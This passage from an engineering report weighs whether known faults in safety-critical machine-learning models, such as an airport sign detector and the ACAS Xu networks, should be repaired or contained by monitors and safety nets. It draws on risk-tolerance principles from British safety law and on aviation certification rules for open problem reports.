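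The argument for keeping a known fault is stronger for learned models in one respect, because every retraining is likely to cause some regression. But it doesn't justify keeping the low-sun fault, which affects one sign in a hundred and causes nearly all of the original detector's failures. It applies better to a condition that occurs once in a million signs.

Adams also counted problems without weighing the harm they did, and considered one customer at a time. A fault that occurs once in 60,000 months of operation would occur about seven times a year in a fleet of a million cars that are each driven 300 hours a year. If each occurrence could kill someone, the manufacturer could not dismiss the fault as too rare to matter.

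## Containing a fault that stays in the model

When a fault has no acceptable repair, or the repair would take too long, a developer can instead contain the fault from outside the model. Suppose the developer of the sign detector abandons the retraining and wants to release the original network with its low-sun fault. That fault makes the detector fail on about 100 signs in 10,000, but the objective allows only 2.

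### Means of containment and their costs

The developer could exclude low sun on wet tarmac from the operational domain. Crews would then taxi without the detector in those conditions and lose the alert for 1% of signs. But someone would have to judge whether the tarmac is wet enough to matter, which is hard. Excluding all low sun would be easier to enforce, because a computer can calculate the sun's position from the time and the aircraft's location and heading. But if low sun affects 8% of signs, crews would lose the alert for eight times as many.

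Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, restricted its operational domain in this way twice in 2026. After one of its cars entered a flooded road in April, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which such floods are likely, according to the recall report filed with the US road-safety agency, NHTSA (2026). Waymo then found that its software could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA's recall notice, which covers 3,871 vehicles, records that Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime. This meant giving up freeway trips to avoid a hazard on a small part of the network. The company began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

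A *monitor* is a program that runs alongside the model and warns when the model's output should not be trusted. For the sign detector, it could check for glare and reflections and tell the crew that the alert is unavailable. The developer must also build and test the monitor, and its false alarms will leave the crew without the detector when it would have worked.

The monitor can also hand control to a conventional function. In the *Simplex architecture*, a simple, trusted controller takes over from a more capable one when a monitor detects danger. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, applies this design to vehicles and robots that rely on neural networks. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, gives guidelines for a similar "safety cage" around learned functions, but does not cover software in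 the highest criticality category. This approach requires a conventional function that can do the job, and developers often use machine learning because they have none.

An independent second channel runs all the time, without needing a monitor to trigger it. The aircraft could compare its satellite position with an airport map that shows every no-entry sign, and alert the crew if either the map or the camera indicates one. A sign would then go unnoticed only if both channels missed it, so the map channel could be allowed to miss up to 2% of the low-sun signs. A second camera network trained on the same photographs would be a poor substitute because it might miss half of the signs in low sun, even if it missed only 1% overall. That would leave about 50 failures in 10,000. Any second channel also adds its own false alerts.

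The cheapest measure is an operating limit in the crew's manual against relying on the alert when the sun is low and the tarmac is wet. However, the alert exists to protect distracted crews, who are likely to forget the instruction.

### How good the monitor has to be

Let c be the monitor's *coverage*, the share of low-sun approaches that it recognises in time. If the crew handles all of those safely, the remaining failures are:

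failures per 10,000 signs ≈ 100 · (1 − c) + 0.3

The 0.3 comes from all other conditions. A monitor that catches 95% of cases leaves about 5 failures in 10,000, still more than twice the objective. To meet the objective of 2 in 10,000, the monitor must catch about 98.3% of cases.

The developer must also demonstrate this figure, using the method applied earlier to failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1.7% of cases, the developer must test it on about 174 independent low-sun approaches, and it must recognise the condition in every one. A monitor that barely meets the requirement would almost always fail this test, and even one with a true coverage of 99.5% would fail more often than not. The developer should therefore aim well above 98.3% or plan a larger test that allows some misses.

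The share of signs affected is also uncertain, with an upper bound of 1.7%. At that bound, the monitor needs coverage of about 99%, and the test grows to about 300 approaches without a miss.

The calculation also holds only if a declared loss of the alert does not count as a failure. If the safety assessment limits lost alerts as strictly as missed signs, switching the detector off in low sun would not help. The developer would then need a second channel that can find the sign.

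### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

For ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks served as a test of formal verification, engineers can identify the bad regions before flight. The original system stores its scores in lookup tables that take up about 4 GB, which is difficult to fit on aircraft computers. The networks need much less memory, but sometimes choose a different advisory. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore combined the networks with a "safety net", made up of the parts of the table that the networks reproduce badly. They built and used the hybrid in five steps:

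1. They trained the networks on the whole table. Overfitting was welcome, because the aim was to copy the table and not to generalise from it.
2. They divided the possible encounters into boxes, with edges at the values listed in the table.
3. For each box, verification tools calculated which advisories the networks could give anywhere inside it.
4. If the networks could give an advisory that the table does not give in that box, or the tools could not rule this out, the box went into the safety net with its table entries.
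5. In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current encounter. If it is in the safety net, the table supplies the advisory. Otherwise the networks do.

The condition for leaving a box to the networks is:

advisories(networks, box) ⊆ advisories(table, box)

A fast tool that overestimates the possible advisories settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes. Slower, exact tools took two to three days on the rest.

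To keep the problem manageable, the team fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only encounters without vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes, each defined by the distance and two angles. Pagetti, a member of the team, reports in the presentation *CertifAI* (2023) that different networks passed the check in 84% to 94% of these boxes. With the best network, the table still had to cover about 18,000 boxes. When the speeds could vary, there were about 37 million boxes, and two networks each passed in about 93% of them. Checking one of these networks took 29 days.

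These percentages do not show how often the table would take over in flight, because some boxes describe much more common encounters than others. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) found that networks typically matched more than 96% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but far fewer of the entries that matter most, those that tell the aircraft to turn. It also points out that keeping parts of the table uses up some of the memory the networks save and complicates the design. It proposes instead compressing the table with decision diagrams, a conventional data structure.

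Published memory figures for the hybrid conflict. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks in its two best versions, and 162 kB and 39 kB for the table extracts. Damour and colleagues put the extracts at about 4 kB each. Pagetti gives 3 MB for the original set of 45 networks. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, so 45 of them would need about 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter, which favours Pagetti's figure. By any of these figures, the hybrid is far smaller than the 4 GB table.

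The proof shows that, at the chosen speeds, the hybrid gives only advisories that the table also gives in the same box. In the roughly 13% of boxes that lie on a boundary between advisories, any of the table's advisories for that box counts as correct. The proof does not show that the aircraft will avoid each other. The argument for that relies on the authorities' acceptance of the table, and the team also compared the two designs in simulated encounters. The proof does not cover other speeds, for which the team relied on the chosen speeds being the worst case "most of the time".

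### A newer version that checks every grid point

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 paper by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, describes the same kind of hybrid for two simplified, openly available systems, one that gives turning advisories and one that tells pilots to climb or descend. The researchers ran the networks on every point in the tables and stored each point where the answer was wrong, instead of proving a property for each box.

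| System | Points checked | Networks correct | Size of networks | Size of stored table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbing and descending | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

In the second system, the networks got about 810,000 points wrong, and the table of exceptions takes up more than 99% of the memory. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the total to about 20 MiB. Both hybrids returned a result in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor, and the system needs only one advisory per second.

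The hybrid always agrees with the table at the grid points, however bad the networks are, because a worse network only makes the table of exceptions larger. Between grid points, the hybrid uses the answer for the nearest one, whereas the original systems interpolate. The proof by Damour and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it covers continuous regions. A full-scale turning system would have about 1.2 billion points for each network to learn, compared with 53,792 here, and the stored table would probably be much larger.

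Neither method can contain the sign detector's fault, because both need a reference table that gives the right answer for every input, and no such table exists for camera images. The developer has to rely on a monitor or a second channel with measured coverage.

### How containment fails

A monitor that uses the same camera as the model can fail for the same reason. Glare that hides the sign may also hide the reflections that show the tarmac is wet. A monitor that combines the calculated position of the sun with the airport's rainfall reports would not depend on the camera.

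Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data, not for a particular fault. Pagetti warns that the monitor that best detects such inputs is not always the best at catching the model's errors. Even one that detects them perfectly can reject correct answers. This kind of monitor could also miss the low-sun fault, because the training set contained a few low-sun images and the monitor may not flag similar ones.

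A correct warning is useless if it comes too late. The sign detector has little more than a second to confirm a sign, so a monitor that also needs twelve images has no margin for delay. It would be better to warn the crew before the aircraft starts to taxi.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, warns drivers too late. The agency's first filing describes four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA extended the investigation to the software that should detect degraded camera vision and alert the driver. In the crashes it had reviewed, that software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. By July, the investigation covered nine crashes, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report.

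Recognizing a hazard in time helps only if the system then responds correctly. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes recall documents stating that, on faster roads, the car might detect a possibly impassable flood and slow down without stopping.

False alarms can make a monitor inadequate even if it meets its coverage target. Suppose the sign detector's monitor also raises an alarm on 5% of approaches in good conditions. In 10,000 approaches, it would give about 98 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so five warnings in six would be needless. Some crews would switch it off. If the monitor catches 99% of low-sun cases but crews disable it on one flight in a hundred and leave the detector on, its effective coverage falls to 98.0%, below the required 98.3%.

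Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real cases. Pagetti criticises studies that score monitors across all possible thresholds, because a monitor in service uses only one. Developers using any of the 174 approaches should therefore test the monitor at its final setting. A less intrusive warning is also risky because people may overlook it. According to the Chinese report, NHTSA is examining a 2024 change that turned Tesla's alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

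Finally, the developer may have described the fault too narrowly. If the network also fails under floodlights on wet tarmac, and 0.1% of signs appear in those conditions, that adds 10 failures per 10,000 signs. A monitor for low sun would prevent none of them, even with perfect coverage.

### Whether containment satisfies an eliminative policy

The strict eliminative policy forbids releasing a model with a known fixable fault. A monitor leaves the model unchanged, so adding one does not satisfy the policy if it is read literally. There are practical reasons to read it this way. Crews can disable a monitor, a later update can break it, and a supplier can sell the same network to a manufacturer that does not install one. A developer who is allowed to rely on containment also has less reason to finish the repair.

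NHTSA's handling of the Waymo flood recall resembles this stricter view. All affected cars had received the operating restrictions by 20 April 2026, but in its letter the agency calls these an interim remedy and describes the actual remedy as still under development.

The opposing argument is that the policy exists to prevent harm, and passengers are exposed to the whole system rather than to the network alone. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, railway and car industries, defines a fault as a cause that may lead to a failure. When the ACAS Xu check module always replaces a wrong advisory with the table's, the network's mistake can no longer cause a failure, so by that definition the complete system does not have the fault.

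This argument is convincing for the hybrid, within the speeds and regions that the proof covers, but not for the sign detector's monitor. The monitor's coverage is 98.3%, so the complete system still misses signs in low sun on wet tarmac, though less often, and the developer knows this. Accepting the remaining misses because they are rare enough means applying the quantitative policy. Excluding the condition from the operational domain has the same weakness if the exclusion depends on a monitor or on the crew's memory.

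An eliminative policy should therefore specify whether it applies to the model or to the complete system. If it applies to the model, the developer must still retrain the network to remove a fixable low-sun fault, and can rely on a monitor to reduce the risk only during development trials. If it applies to the system, the developer can leave the fault in the network but must show that the containment works for every input the fault affects.

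## Choosing between the two policies

Whether to fix or accept a known fault depends on the model's job, including how bad its worst failure could be, and on the fault itself, including whether anyone can describe what triggers it.

### When to insist on a repair

The case for eliminating known faults is strong when a failure could kill many people. Every copy of a model has the same faults, so one event can trigger them everywhere at once. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a power cut affecting traffic lights could cause many severe crashes among driverless cars at the same time. An average failure rate does not distinguish one accident that kills ten people from ten accidents that kill one each. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain, notes that society minds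 the single large accident more.

Risk assessments combine the probability of an event with its severity, but this calculation fails for the most extreme events. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which deals with the most advanced AI models, points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear infinite, even if its probability were negligible.

When a failure would be catastrophic, the permitted failure rate is usually too low to verify by testing. Suppose a developer wants to leave a fault in a flight-critical model because its trigger should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The fleet in Rushby's calculation would have to fly for 15,000 years without encountering the trigger to confirm this. Repairing the fault is almost certainly quicker, but it would not show that the rest of the model stays within the permitted failure rate, so the function would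 still need protection from outside the model.

Elimination also works best on faults with a clear trigger and a repair that someone can check. The developer can then collect the affected inputs, and a reviewer can tell when the work is finished. The ACAS Xu networks come closest to this, because a verifier can prove that a repair has worked. For low sun on wet tarmac, the reviewer has only test results on new images.

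An attacker can make a fault occur far more often than its measured rate. Suppose a pattern of stickers makes driverless cars ignore a stop sign, and would appear by chance on one sign in a billion. If someone who learns of the pattern puts it on 100 signs, and 10,000 of the cars pass each sign every day, the fault occurs a million times a day. In Pai's formula, the attacker has changed p(x), the probability that each input occurs. Repairing the fault stops this attack, but not others that the attacker has yet to find.

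### When to rely on a measured rate

Of the sign detector's 200 apparent misses, 60 had nothing in common. A developer told to fix these 60 would have nothing definite to do, but a limit on the failure rate would still apply to them. Burton concludes that safety arguments for machine learning, unlike those for traditional software, will require statistics on the remaining failures.

The developer also needs to know how often each situation occurs. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of checking X-ray images of welds. In one, an inspector examines every image for £350 and is assumed never to make a mistake. In another, a neural network examines the images first, and the inspector sees only those that seem to show one of the two most dangerous defects. In tests, the network classified 9 of 169 defective welds as sound. The mixed method still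 had the lower expected cost if more than about 84.5% of the welds were sound, assuming that the three kinds of defect were equally common. Below that share, it was cheaper to have the inspector examine every image. To choose between these methods, a company therefore needs to know what share of its welds are sound, as well as how the network performs in tests.

Measuring the failure rate is practical when the tolerable rate is high enough to verify by testing, as it is for functions whose failure has minor effects. It becomes essential when repairs cause regressions, because fixing known faults can then make the model worse overall.

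| Consideration | Favours the eliminative policy | Favours the quantitative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Catastrophic | Minor |
| Tolerable rate | Too low to measure | Within reach of testing |
| Wrong outputs | Share a trigger that people can describe | Scattered and partly unavoidable |
| Exposure | Unknown, or under an attacker's control | Well recorded and stable |
| Repair | Someone can verify it | Causes regression |

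The sign detector has features from both columns. Its failures have minor effects and its objective is testable, but the low-sun fault has a clear trigger, and the trial retraining repaired it cleanly. A developer in this position can use different policies for different faults.

### Requiring both: a factory robot

In 2021, researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, proposed that a safety-critical learned component should meet two criteria. The first sets a quantitative limit on its failures. The second requires the developer to reduce the remaining risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP).

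One example is a driverless vehicle that carries material around a factory. Existing vehicles keep people safe without machine learning, but they cannot watch people's eyes and hand signals and adapt to them, as a forklift driver does. The new vehicle would use a learned component to recognise when a person has noticed it and is giving way. The dangerous error is detecting this signal when nobody has given it.

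The first criterion is that the component may make this error in at most one in N cases, within its described conditions of use. The researchers assume that N comes from a comparison with human drivers, since the vehicle should be at least as safe as a forklift with an operator. Comparing it with older machines is often impossible because none does the same job. Many existing standards instead require a machine to add almost nothing to the general death rate, which can mean a failure rate so low that learned components struggle to reach it.

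The developer presents the evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe. The argument has a separate branch for each criterion and follows the component through five phases:

| Phase | Evidence that the limit is met | Evidence that risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defines N and the conditions of use | Sets requirements that guide the later work |
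| Construction | None | Developers improve the model until more effort brings little gain |
| Analysis | None | Trial results reveal weaknesses and show when progress has levelled off |
| Testing | Unused, representative data show that the error rate is below 1 in N | None |
| Operation | Checks confirm that conditions still match those tested | The vehicle detects unreliable situations, such as poor lighting, and collects data for improvements |

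Developers have used the data from construction and analysis to shape the model, so those data provide no evidence about whether it meets the limit. Testing cannot support the second criterion because its purpose is to judge the finished model, not to improve it. As an example, the researchers suggest accepting a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly confirming the limit. Meeting that standard requires about 9.2 × N independent cases without an error, or 9,200 if N is 1,000.

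Either criterion can require more work than the other. A developer might meet the limit early and still have easy improvements to make, or might run out of reasonable improvements before reaching the limit, in which case the component is not safe enough to use. The researchers mention a traffic-sign recogniser that was among the best available but might get one stop sign in 200 wrong. Its developers may have done everything practicable, but a car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way to other drivers.

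### How much effort is reasonable

The key British case on what is reasonably practicable is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For a repair, the developer may leave the fault in place only if:

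cost of the repair > D × value of the harm it would prevent

D is the disproportion factor, which is greater than one so that doubtful cases favour safety. HSE has no fixed formula for D and expects it to rise with the risk. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE says that its nuclear inspectors start from values of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE also warns there that a cost-benefit calculation cannot be the only argument for leaving out a precaution.

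This test limits when a developer can call a fault unfixable. HSE does not let an employer's finances affect the decision, and it does not assume that a practice is good enough just because a whole industry follows it. If several measures pass the test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* adds upper limits that apply whatever the cost. As a guideline, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public, the figure is 1 in 10,000. HSE considers a risk of 1 in a million very low, but still expects employers to take any reasonably practicable measure when the risk is lower than that. HSE (2025) is revising its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind these limits. It treats the duty to take reasonably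 practicable measures as covering AI in the workplace too.

The duty to reduce risk is a less strict version of the eliminative policy, because it lets a developer keep a fault that would be extremely expensive to fix. It is also broader, because it covers any reasonable measure, including further tests, so a developer cannot avoid the duty by not looking for faults.

Di Francesco and colleagues calculate when further testing stops being worthwhile. Their network correctly classified all 60 test welds with a defect called lack of penetration. Because 60 successes cannot rule out errors, they still estimate a 1 in 64 chance that it would classify the next such weld as sound. For a project with 100 of these welds, they value perfect knowledge of the network's reliability at up to £5,107. They treat the risk as low enough once further checks cost more than they are worth. HSE's test is stricter,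 because the cost must be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If that meant three times the benefit, the company would have to spend up to about £15,000 on checks.

### Why each criterion needs the other

A limit is the worst result that a regulator will accept. Meeting it is no reason for a developer to skip a day's work that would prevent a death. The limit is also a compromise between safety and what developers can achieve, so an easy improvement shows that this model can do better.

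Repairing every known fault gives no information about the faults that nobody has found. Suppose that two developers of sign detectors repair every fault they know of. One then tests its detector on 100 complete approaches and the other on 23,000, and neither sees a failure. Both detectors comply with the eliminative policy, but with 95% confidence the first developer can claim only that the failure rate is below 3%, while the second can claim that it is below 1.3 in 10,000.

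### Three invented decisions

**A cheap fix for a rare fatal fault.** Factory robots operate near 10,000 workers. The developer estimates that each worker has a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of being killed by a robot, half the agreed limit of 1 in 100,000. In testing, the developer also finds that the robots sometimes mistake a worker with a long box on one shoulder for someone waving the robot on. This fault contributes 1 in a million to each worker's yearly risk, so over ten years it would cause 0.1 deaths on average.

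Suppose the developer values preventing a death at £2 million. British railways use a standard figure of this kind in safety decisions, according to RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. At that value, removing the fault is worth £200,000. New images, retraining and a repeat of the final tests cost £80,000, and the trial shows no regression. The quantitative policy alone would allow the fault to stay, but the combined and eliminative policies both require the repair.

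The result depends on how common the fault is and how many workers are counted. If the fault were ten times rarer, the repair would be worth £20,000, and even a factor of 3 would justify spending only £60,000. HSE expects an employer to vary such estimates before rejecting a precaution. An employer who counted only the 100 workers at one factory would put the benefit at £2,000 and refuse to pay, although one repair would protect all 10,000. The developer should therefore count the benefit across every site that uses the model.

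**A costly fix with regression for a minor fault.** Another version of the sign detector fails on signs half covered by snow, which make up 1 in 10,000 of the signs it encounters. Snow therefore causes 1 failure per 10,000 signs and all other conditions cause 0.3, for a total of 1.3, which is below the objective of 2. Retraining the network would reduce the snow failures to 0.1 but raise the miss probability per image in other conditions from 0.092 to 0.11. By the binomial formula, failures in those conditions would then rise to 0.9, for a total of 1.0.

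The retraining costs £400,000 and would prevent about 62 missed alerts if the fleet passes 2.4 million signs in ten years. Pilots usually see the sign anyway, so suppose a missed alert costs £500 on average in delays and other harm. The benefit is then £31,000. The cost is 13 times as high, which exceeds even the factor of 10 for high public risks, so the developer may leave the fault in place but should record it. If the miss probability elsewhere had risen to 0.12, the total would have been 1.7, and the repair would have been a mistake even if it were free.

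HSE's rule on transferred risk supports this method. When a precaution creates more of the same hazard for someone else, the added risk counts against its benefit. The new misses pose the same hazard as the old ones, so the developer can subtract them from the benefit of the fix.

**Fewer injuries overall, but more in one group.** Human-driven taxis in a city seriously injure 50 people a year, two of whom use wheelchairs. Trials suggest that driverless taxis would injure 30, but eight of them would be wheelchair users, because the network often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs between parked cars. A new sensor would bring the number of wheelchair users injured back to two. Fitting it to 2,000 taxis at £20,000 each would cost £40 million.

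The average is 40% better than before, so the taxis would pass a single limit based on human drivers. The cost test would not require the sensor either. The sensor would prevent 30 injuries over five years, and at £100,000 per injury the benefit is £3 million, less than a thirteenth of the cost. Small groups fare badly in this calculation because they have few injuries to prevent.

The combined policy therefore also needs a limit for each group that could face unusual risk. If the limit for wheelchair users is that they must not be in more danger than before, the operator must fit the sensor, contain the fault by keeping the taxis off streets with parked cars, or not release the taxis. HSE similarly tells its inspectors to consider the person most exposed to a hazard, and its upper limits apply to individuals rather than to the population.

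### The cost of waiting for a repair

A strict rule against known faults can delay a model that is safer than what it replaces. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region where driverless cars would kill 50, two of them because of a known fault that takes a year to fix. Waiting for the repair would prevent those two deaths but lead to 50 more overall. Koopman and Widen trace a similar argument to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which they read as calling for driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers.

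The argument is sound if the figure of 50 lives is correct, but that is hard to establish before release. American roads have about one death per 74 million miles driven. A company would need about 220 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each. Zipper (2026) still wrote in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody knew.

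The comparison must also be fair, which rules out comparing a new robotaxi in good weather with an average car that is 12 years old and has to drive in snow. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with the feature on than off. Their cars still looked much safer than the national average because the cars' other safety equipment hid the harm.

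Even with good evidence, a regulator has more choices than release and delay. It can approve the cars for all conditions except those that trigger the fault, or approve them with a deadline for the repair. A deadline addresses the main worry about early release, that a company already earning money from a model has less reason to finish the repair. When the evidence of a large benefit is strong and neither option is available, the strict eliminative policy is the wrong choice.

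### Averages that hide concentrated harm

Koopman imagines in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that driverless cars reduce American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran a red light. Koopman does not expect this to happen, but uses it to show that a lower total is not enough to make a technology acceptable.

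A real, much milder example comes from Britain in the late 1990s. The average yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level that HSE regards as very low. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average.

The quantitative policy does not have to rely on a single average. Burton suggests that requirements could also cap consecutive errors or demand similar error rates for different kinds of input. But checking each kind separately takes many more tests. If showing that the model is safe for one kind of input takes 23,000 tests, showing it for ten kinds takes 230,000. Developers also cannot list every kind in advance, so they need to search for faults to find out which ones to protect.

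Koopman therefore proposes that a driverless car must be no more dangerous on average than a comparable human-driven car, must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, and must have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall. The last requirement is close to an eliminative policy. It also resembles American practice. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the road-safety agency acts on patterns of harm and has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risk.

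### Is a known danger morally worse?

Many people would judge a developer more harshly for a death from a fault on its list than for one from an undiscovered fault. In the first case, the developer could have predicted how someone would die but released the model anyway. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author of the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* who compares road trials of driverless cars with drug trials. That author believes a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted, and doubts that statistics are enough to justify continuing the road trials.

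Blame depends more plausibly on whether a developer neglected a reasonable precaution than on whether it knew about the fault. A victim is no better off for having died of an unknown fault, and if knowledge alone made developers guilty, the most careful testers would be the most guilty because they find the most faults. By the standard of reasonable precaution, a company is to blame if it skips an £80,000 repair with benefits worth £200,000, or if it finds no faults because it hardly tested. It is not to blame for leaving the snow fault in the sign detector, because the repair would do so little good.

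A developer who knows about a fault also has a duty to warn people. Regulators approve drugs with known side effects when the benefits are greater, and patients can read about the side effects before deciding whether to take the drug. A developer can likewise tell pilots that the detector is unreliable when snow covers part of a sign. But a warning does little for a pedestrian, who has not agreed to share the road with a driverless car and cannot tell which faults it has. Accepting a known fault therefore needs a stronger justification when it endangers bystanders than when it endangers only informed users.

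## How aircraft certification treats known faults

Aviation regulators can approve an aircraft whose software has known faults if the applicant (usually the manufacturer) has recorded them and accounted for their effect on safety. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) sets out the usual procedure. It is an "acceptable means of compliance" (AMC), so an applicant may meet the rules in another way if EASA agrees that it is equally safe.

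EASA developed the technical content jointly with the FAA, which published its equivalent, also voluntary, as circular AC 20-189, *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022). The European text does not mention machine learning, but it shows how certification already handles the choice between fixing and accepting a fault.

### From problem report to decision

A *problem report* records behaviour that looks wrong, a departure from the planned development process, or a flaw in the project's documents and data. An *open problem report* is one that the applicant has not closed by the time of approval. The procedure has five steps:

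1. The developer records the problem.
2. The developer assigns it to one of four classes, according to the most serious effect it could have.
3. The developer works out how the problem limits the use of the product and which other open problems are related to it. If the problem can affect a function, the developer also looks for the technical cause.
4. The applicant resolves the problem or explains why it can remain.
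5. The applicant summarises the open problems for the companies affected and, on request, for the authority.

The table lists the classes from highest to lowest, with invented examples. A problem that fits several classes belongs in the highest one.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | May lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic effect, or break the operating rules | An automatic brake ignores some signs |
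| Functional | Affects a function, but with minor effects at most | A warning light comes on late |
| Process | The team broke its own procedures, with no possible effect on safety or function | A manager signed a training record after the deadline |
| Life-cycle data | A flaw in a document or record, with no possible effect on safety or function | The description of a data set contains a typing mistake |

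EASA warns developers not to use the "process" class for a lapse that left a requirement only partly verified. Nobody knows what effect such a gap might have, so the developer must classify it as functional or significant. For example, if the sign detector is required to work in all daylight but the testers never photographed signs in low sun, the developer could not put that gap in the "process" class. The rule removes some of the incentive to test less, but only for conditions that a requirement covers.

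A problem counts as resolved once the developer has corrected or fully mitigated it and verified the result, but it counts as closed only after a formal review has confirmed this. A repaired fault that is awaiting review therefore still counts as open.

The summary report must describe each problem and the conditions in which it occurs in terms that the recipients can understand. Developers must also have a way to share reports between products that may have the same problem. Sharing reports matters for learned models because every copy of a network has the same faults.

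### The deciding rule

The rule for step 4 is that the applicant should resolve a significant problem before approval unless there is sufficient mitigation or justification to show that its effect on safety is acceptable. In short:

resolve before approval if: significant, and neither sufficiently mitigated nor sufficiently justified

Unlike the eliminative policy, the rule does not depend on whether the fault can be fixed. An applicant may leave a fixable fault in place if it is only functional, or if it is significant but justified. A severe fault that nobody can fix blocks approval unless the applicant can mitigate or justify it, whereas the strict eliminative policy would allow it.

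The rule also contains no failure rate. An applicant could offer a measured rate as a justification, but the guidance doesn't specify how low the rate must be or define "sufficient". Much therefore depends on the judgement of the applicant and any authority that reviews the case.

Containing a fault can count as full mitigation or as sufficient mitigation. Full mitigation resolves a problem just as a correction does, so the rule applies to the complete system and not to the model alone. The hybrid ACAS Xu design, whose table overrides the networks wherever they might be wrong, could count as full mitigation within the speeds its proof covers. A monitor that catches 98.3% of low-sun approaches could not reasonably count as full mitigation, but it might still count as sufficient.

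A safeguard can also lower a fault's class. If it reduces the fault's worst effect from major to minor, the fault is reclassified as functional and the rule no longer applies. EASA lets developers count a safeguard only if they control it or have checked it with whoever does. A camera supplier, for example, could not assume that the aircraft manufacturer will install a monitor.

The FAA used similar reasoning about Boeing's 737 MAX 10 in October 2026. It cleared a navigation software problem because pilots remain in control when it occurs, according to *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026). *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that this decision opened the way for the aircraft's certification.

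### Classifying the low-sun fault as a pilot alert

The sign detector only assists the pilots, so a missed sign has minor effects. AMC 20-189 applies only to equipment that could contribute to major or worse effects, so strictly it does not cover the detector. A developer who used its classes anyway would classify the fault as functional, and the deciding rule would not require a repair.

The detector still could not be approved, because it must also meet its own performance requirement. Pai's limit is 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations, and the low-sun fault causes about 100 in 10,000. The developer could not relax the limit enough to accept the fault, because the safety objective for minor effects allows only one such event in 1,000 flight hours. If an average flight lasts two hours and passes two signs, the detector would miss about one sign every 100 flight hours.

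The classification also depends on what pilots do. In September, EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human role must be realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. If crews came to rely on the alert and stopped looking for signs themselves, a missed sign could become more than a minor event.

### Classifying the same fault in an automatic brake

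Now suppose the same network controls an automatic brake that stops the aircraft at no-entry signs, and the safety assessment rates a missed sign as major. That rating puts the system at assurance level C, where the limit is one such event per 100,000 flight hours.

EASA also has a separate, numbered scale for how people and AI divide work. Level 1 covers assistance to people, Level 2 covers cooperation in which the system can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention. The alert belongs at Level 1, and the brake probably at Level 2.

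The low-sun fault is now significant. At one missed sign per 100 flight hours, the brake exceeds its limit a thousandfold if every missed sign counts as a major event. The applicant would have to choose among the following responses:

- Retrain the network and verify that the fault is gone.
- Add a second channel, such as satellite position and an airport map, that stops the aircraft at every sign the network misses in low sun. Only a channel that never fails in those conditions would fully mitigate the fault.
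- Use a monitor to warn the crew and hand over braking to them. The monitor would have to recognise at least 99.9% of low-sun approaches, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent approaches without a miss.
- Justify the fault as rare. This would work only if low sun on wet tarmac affected fewer than one sign in 100,000, when it actually affects one in 100.

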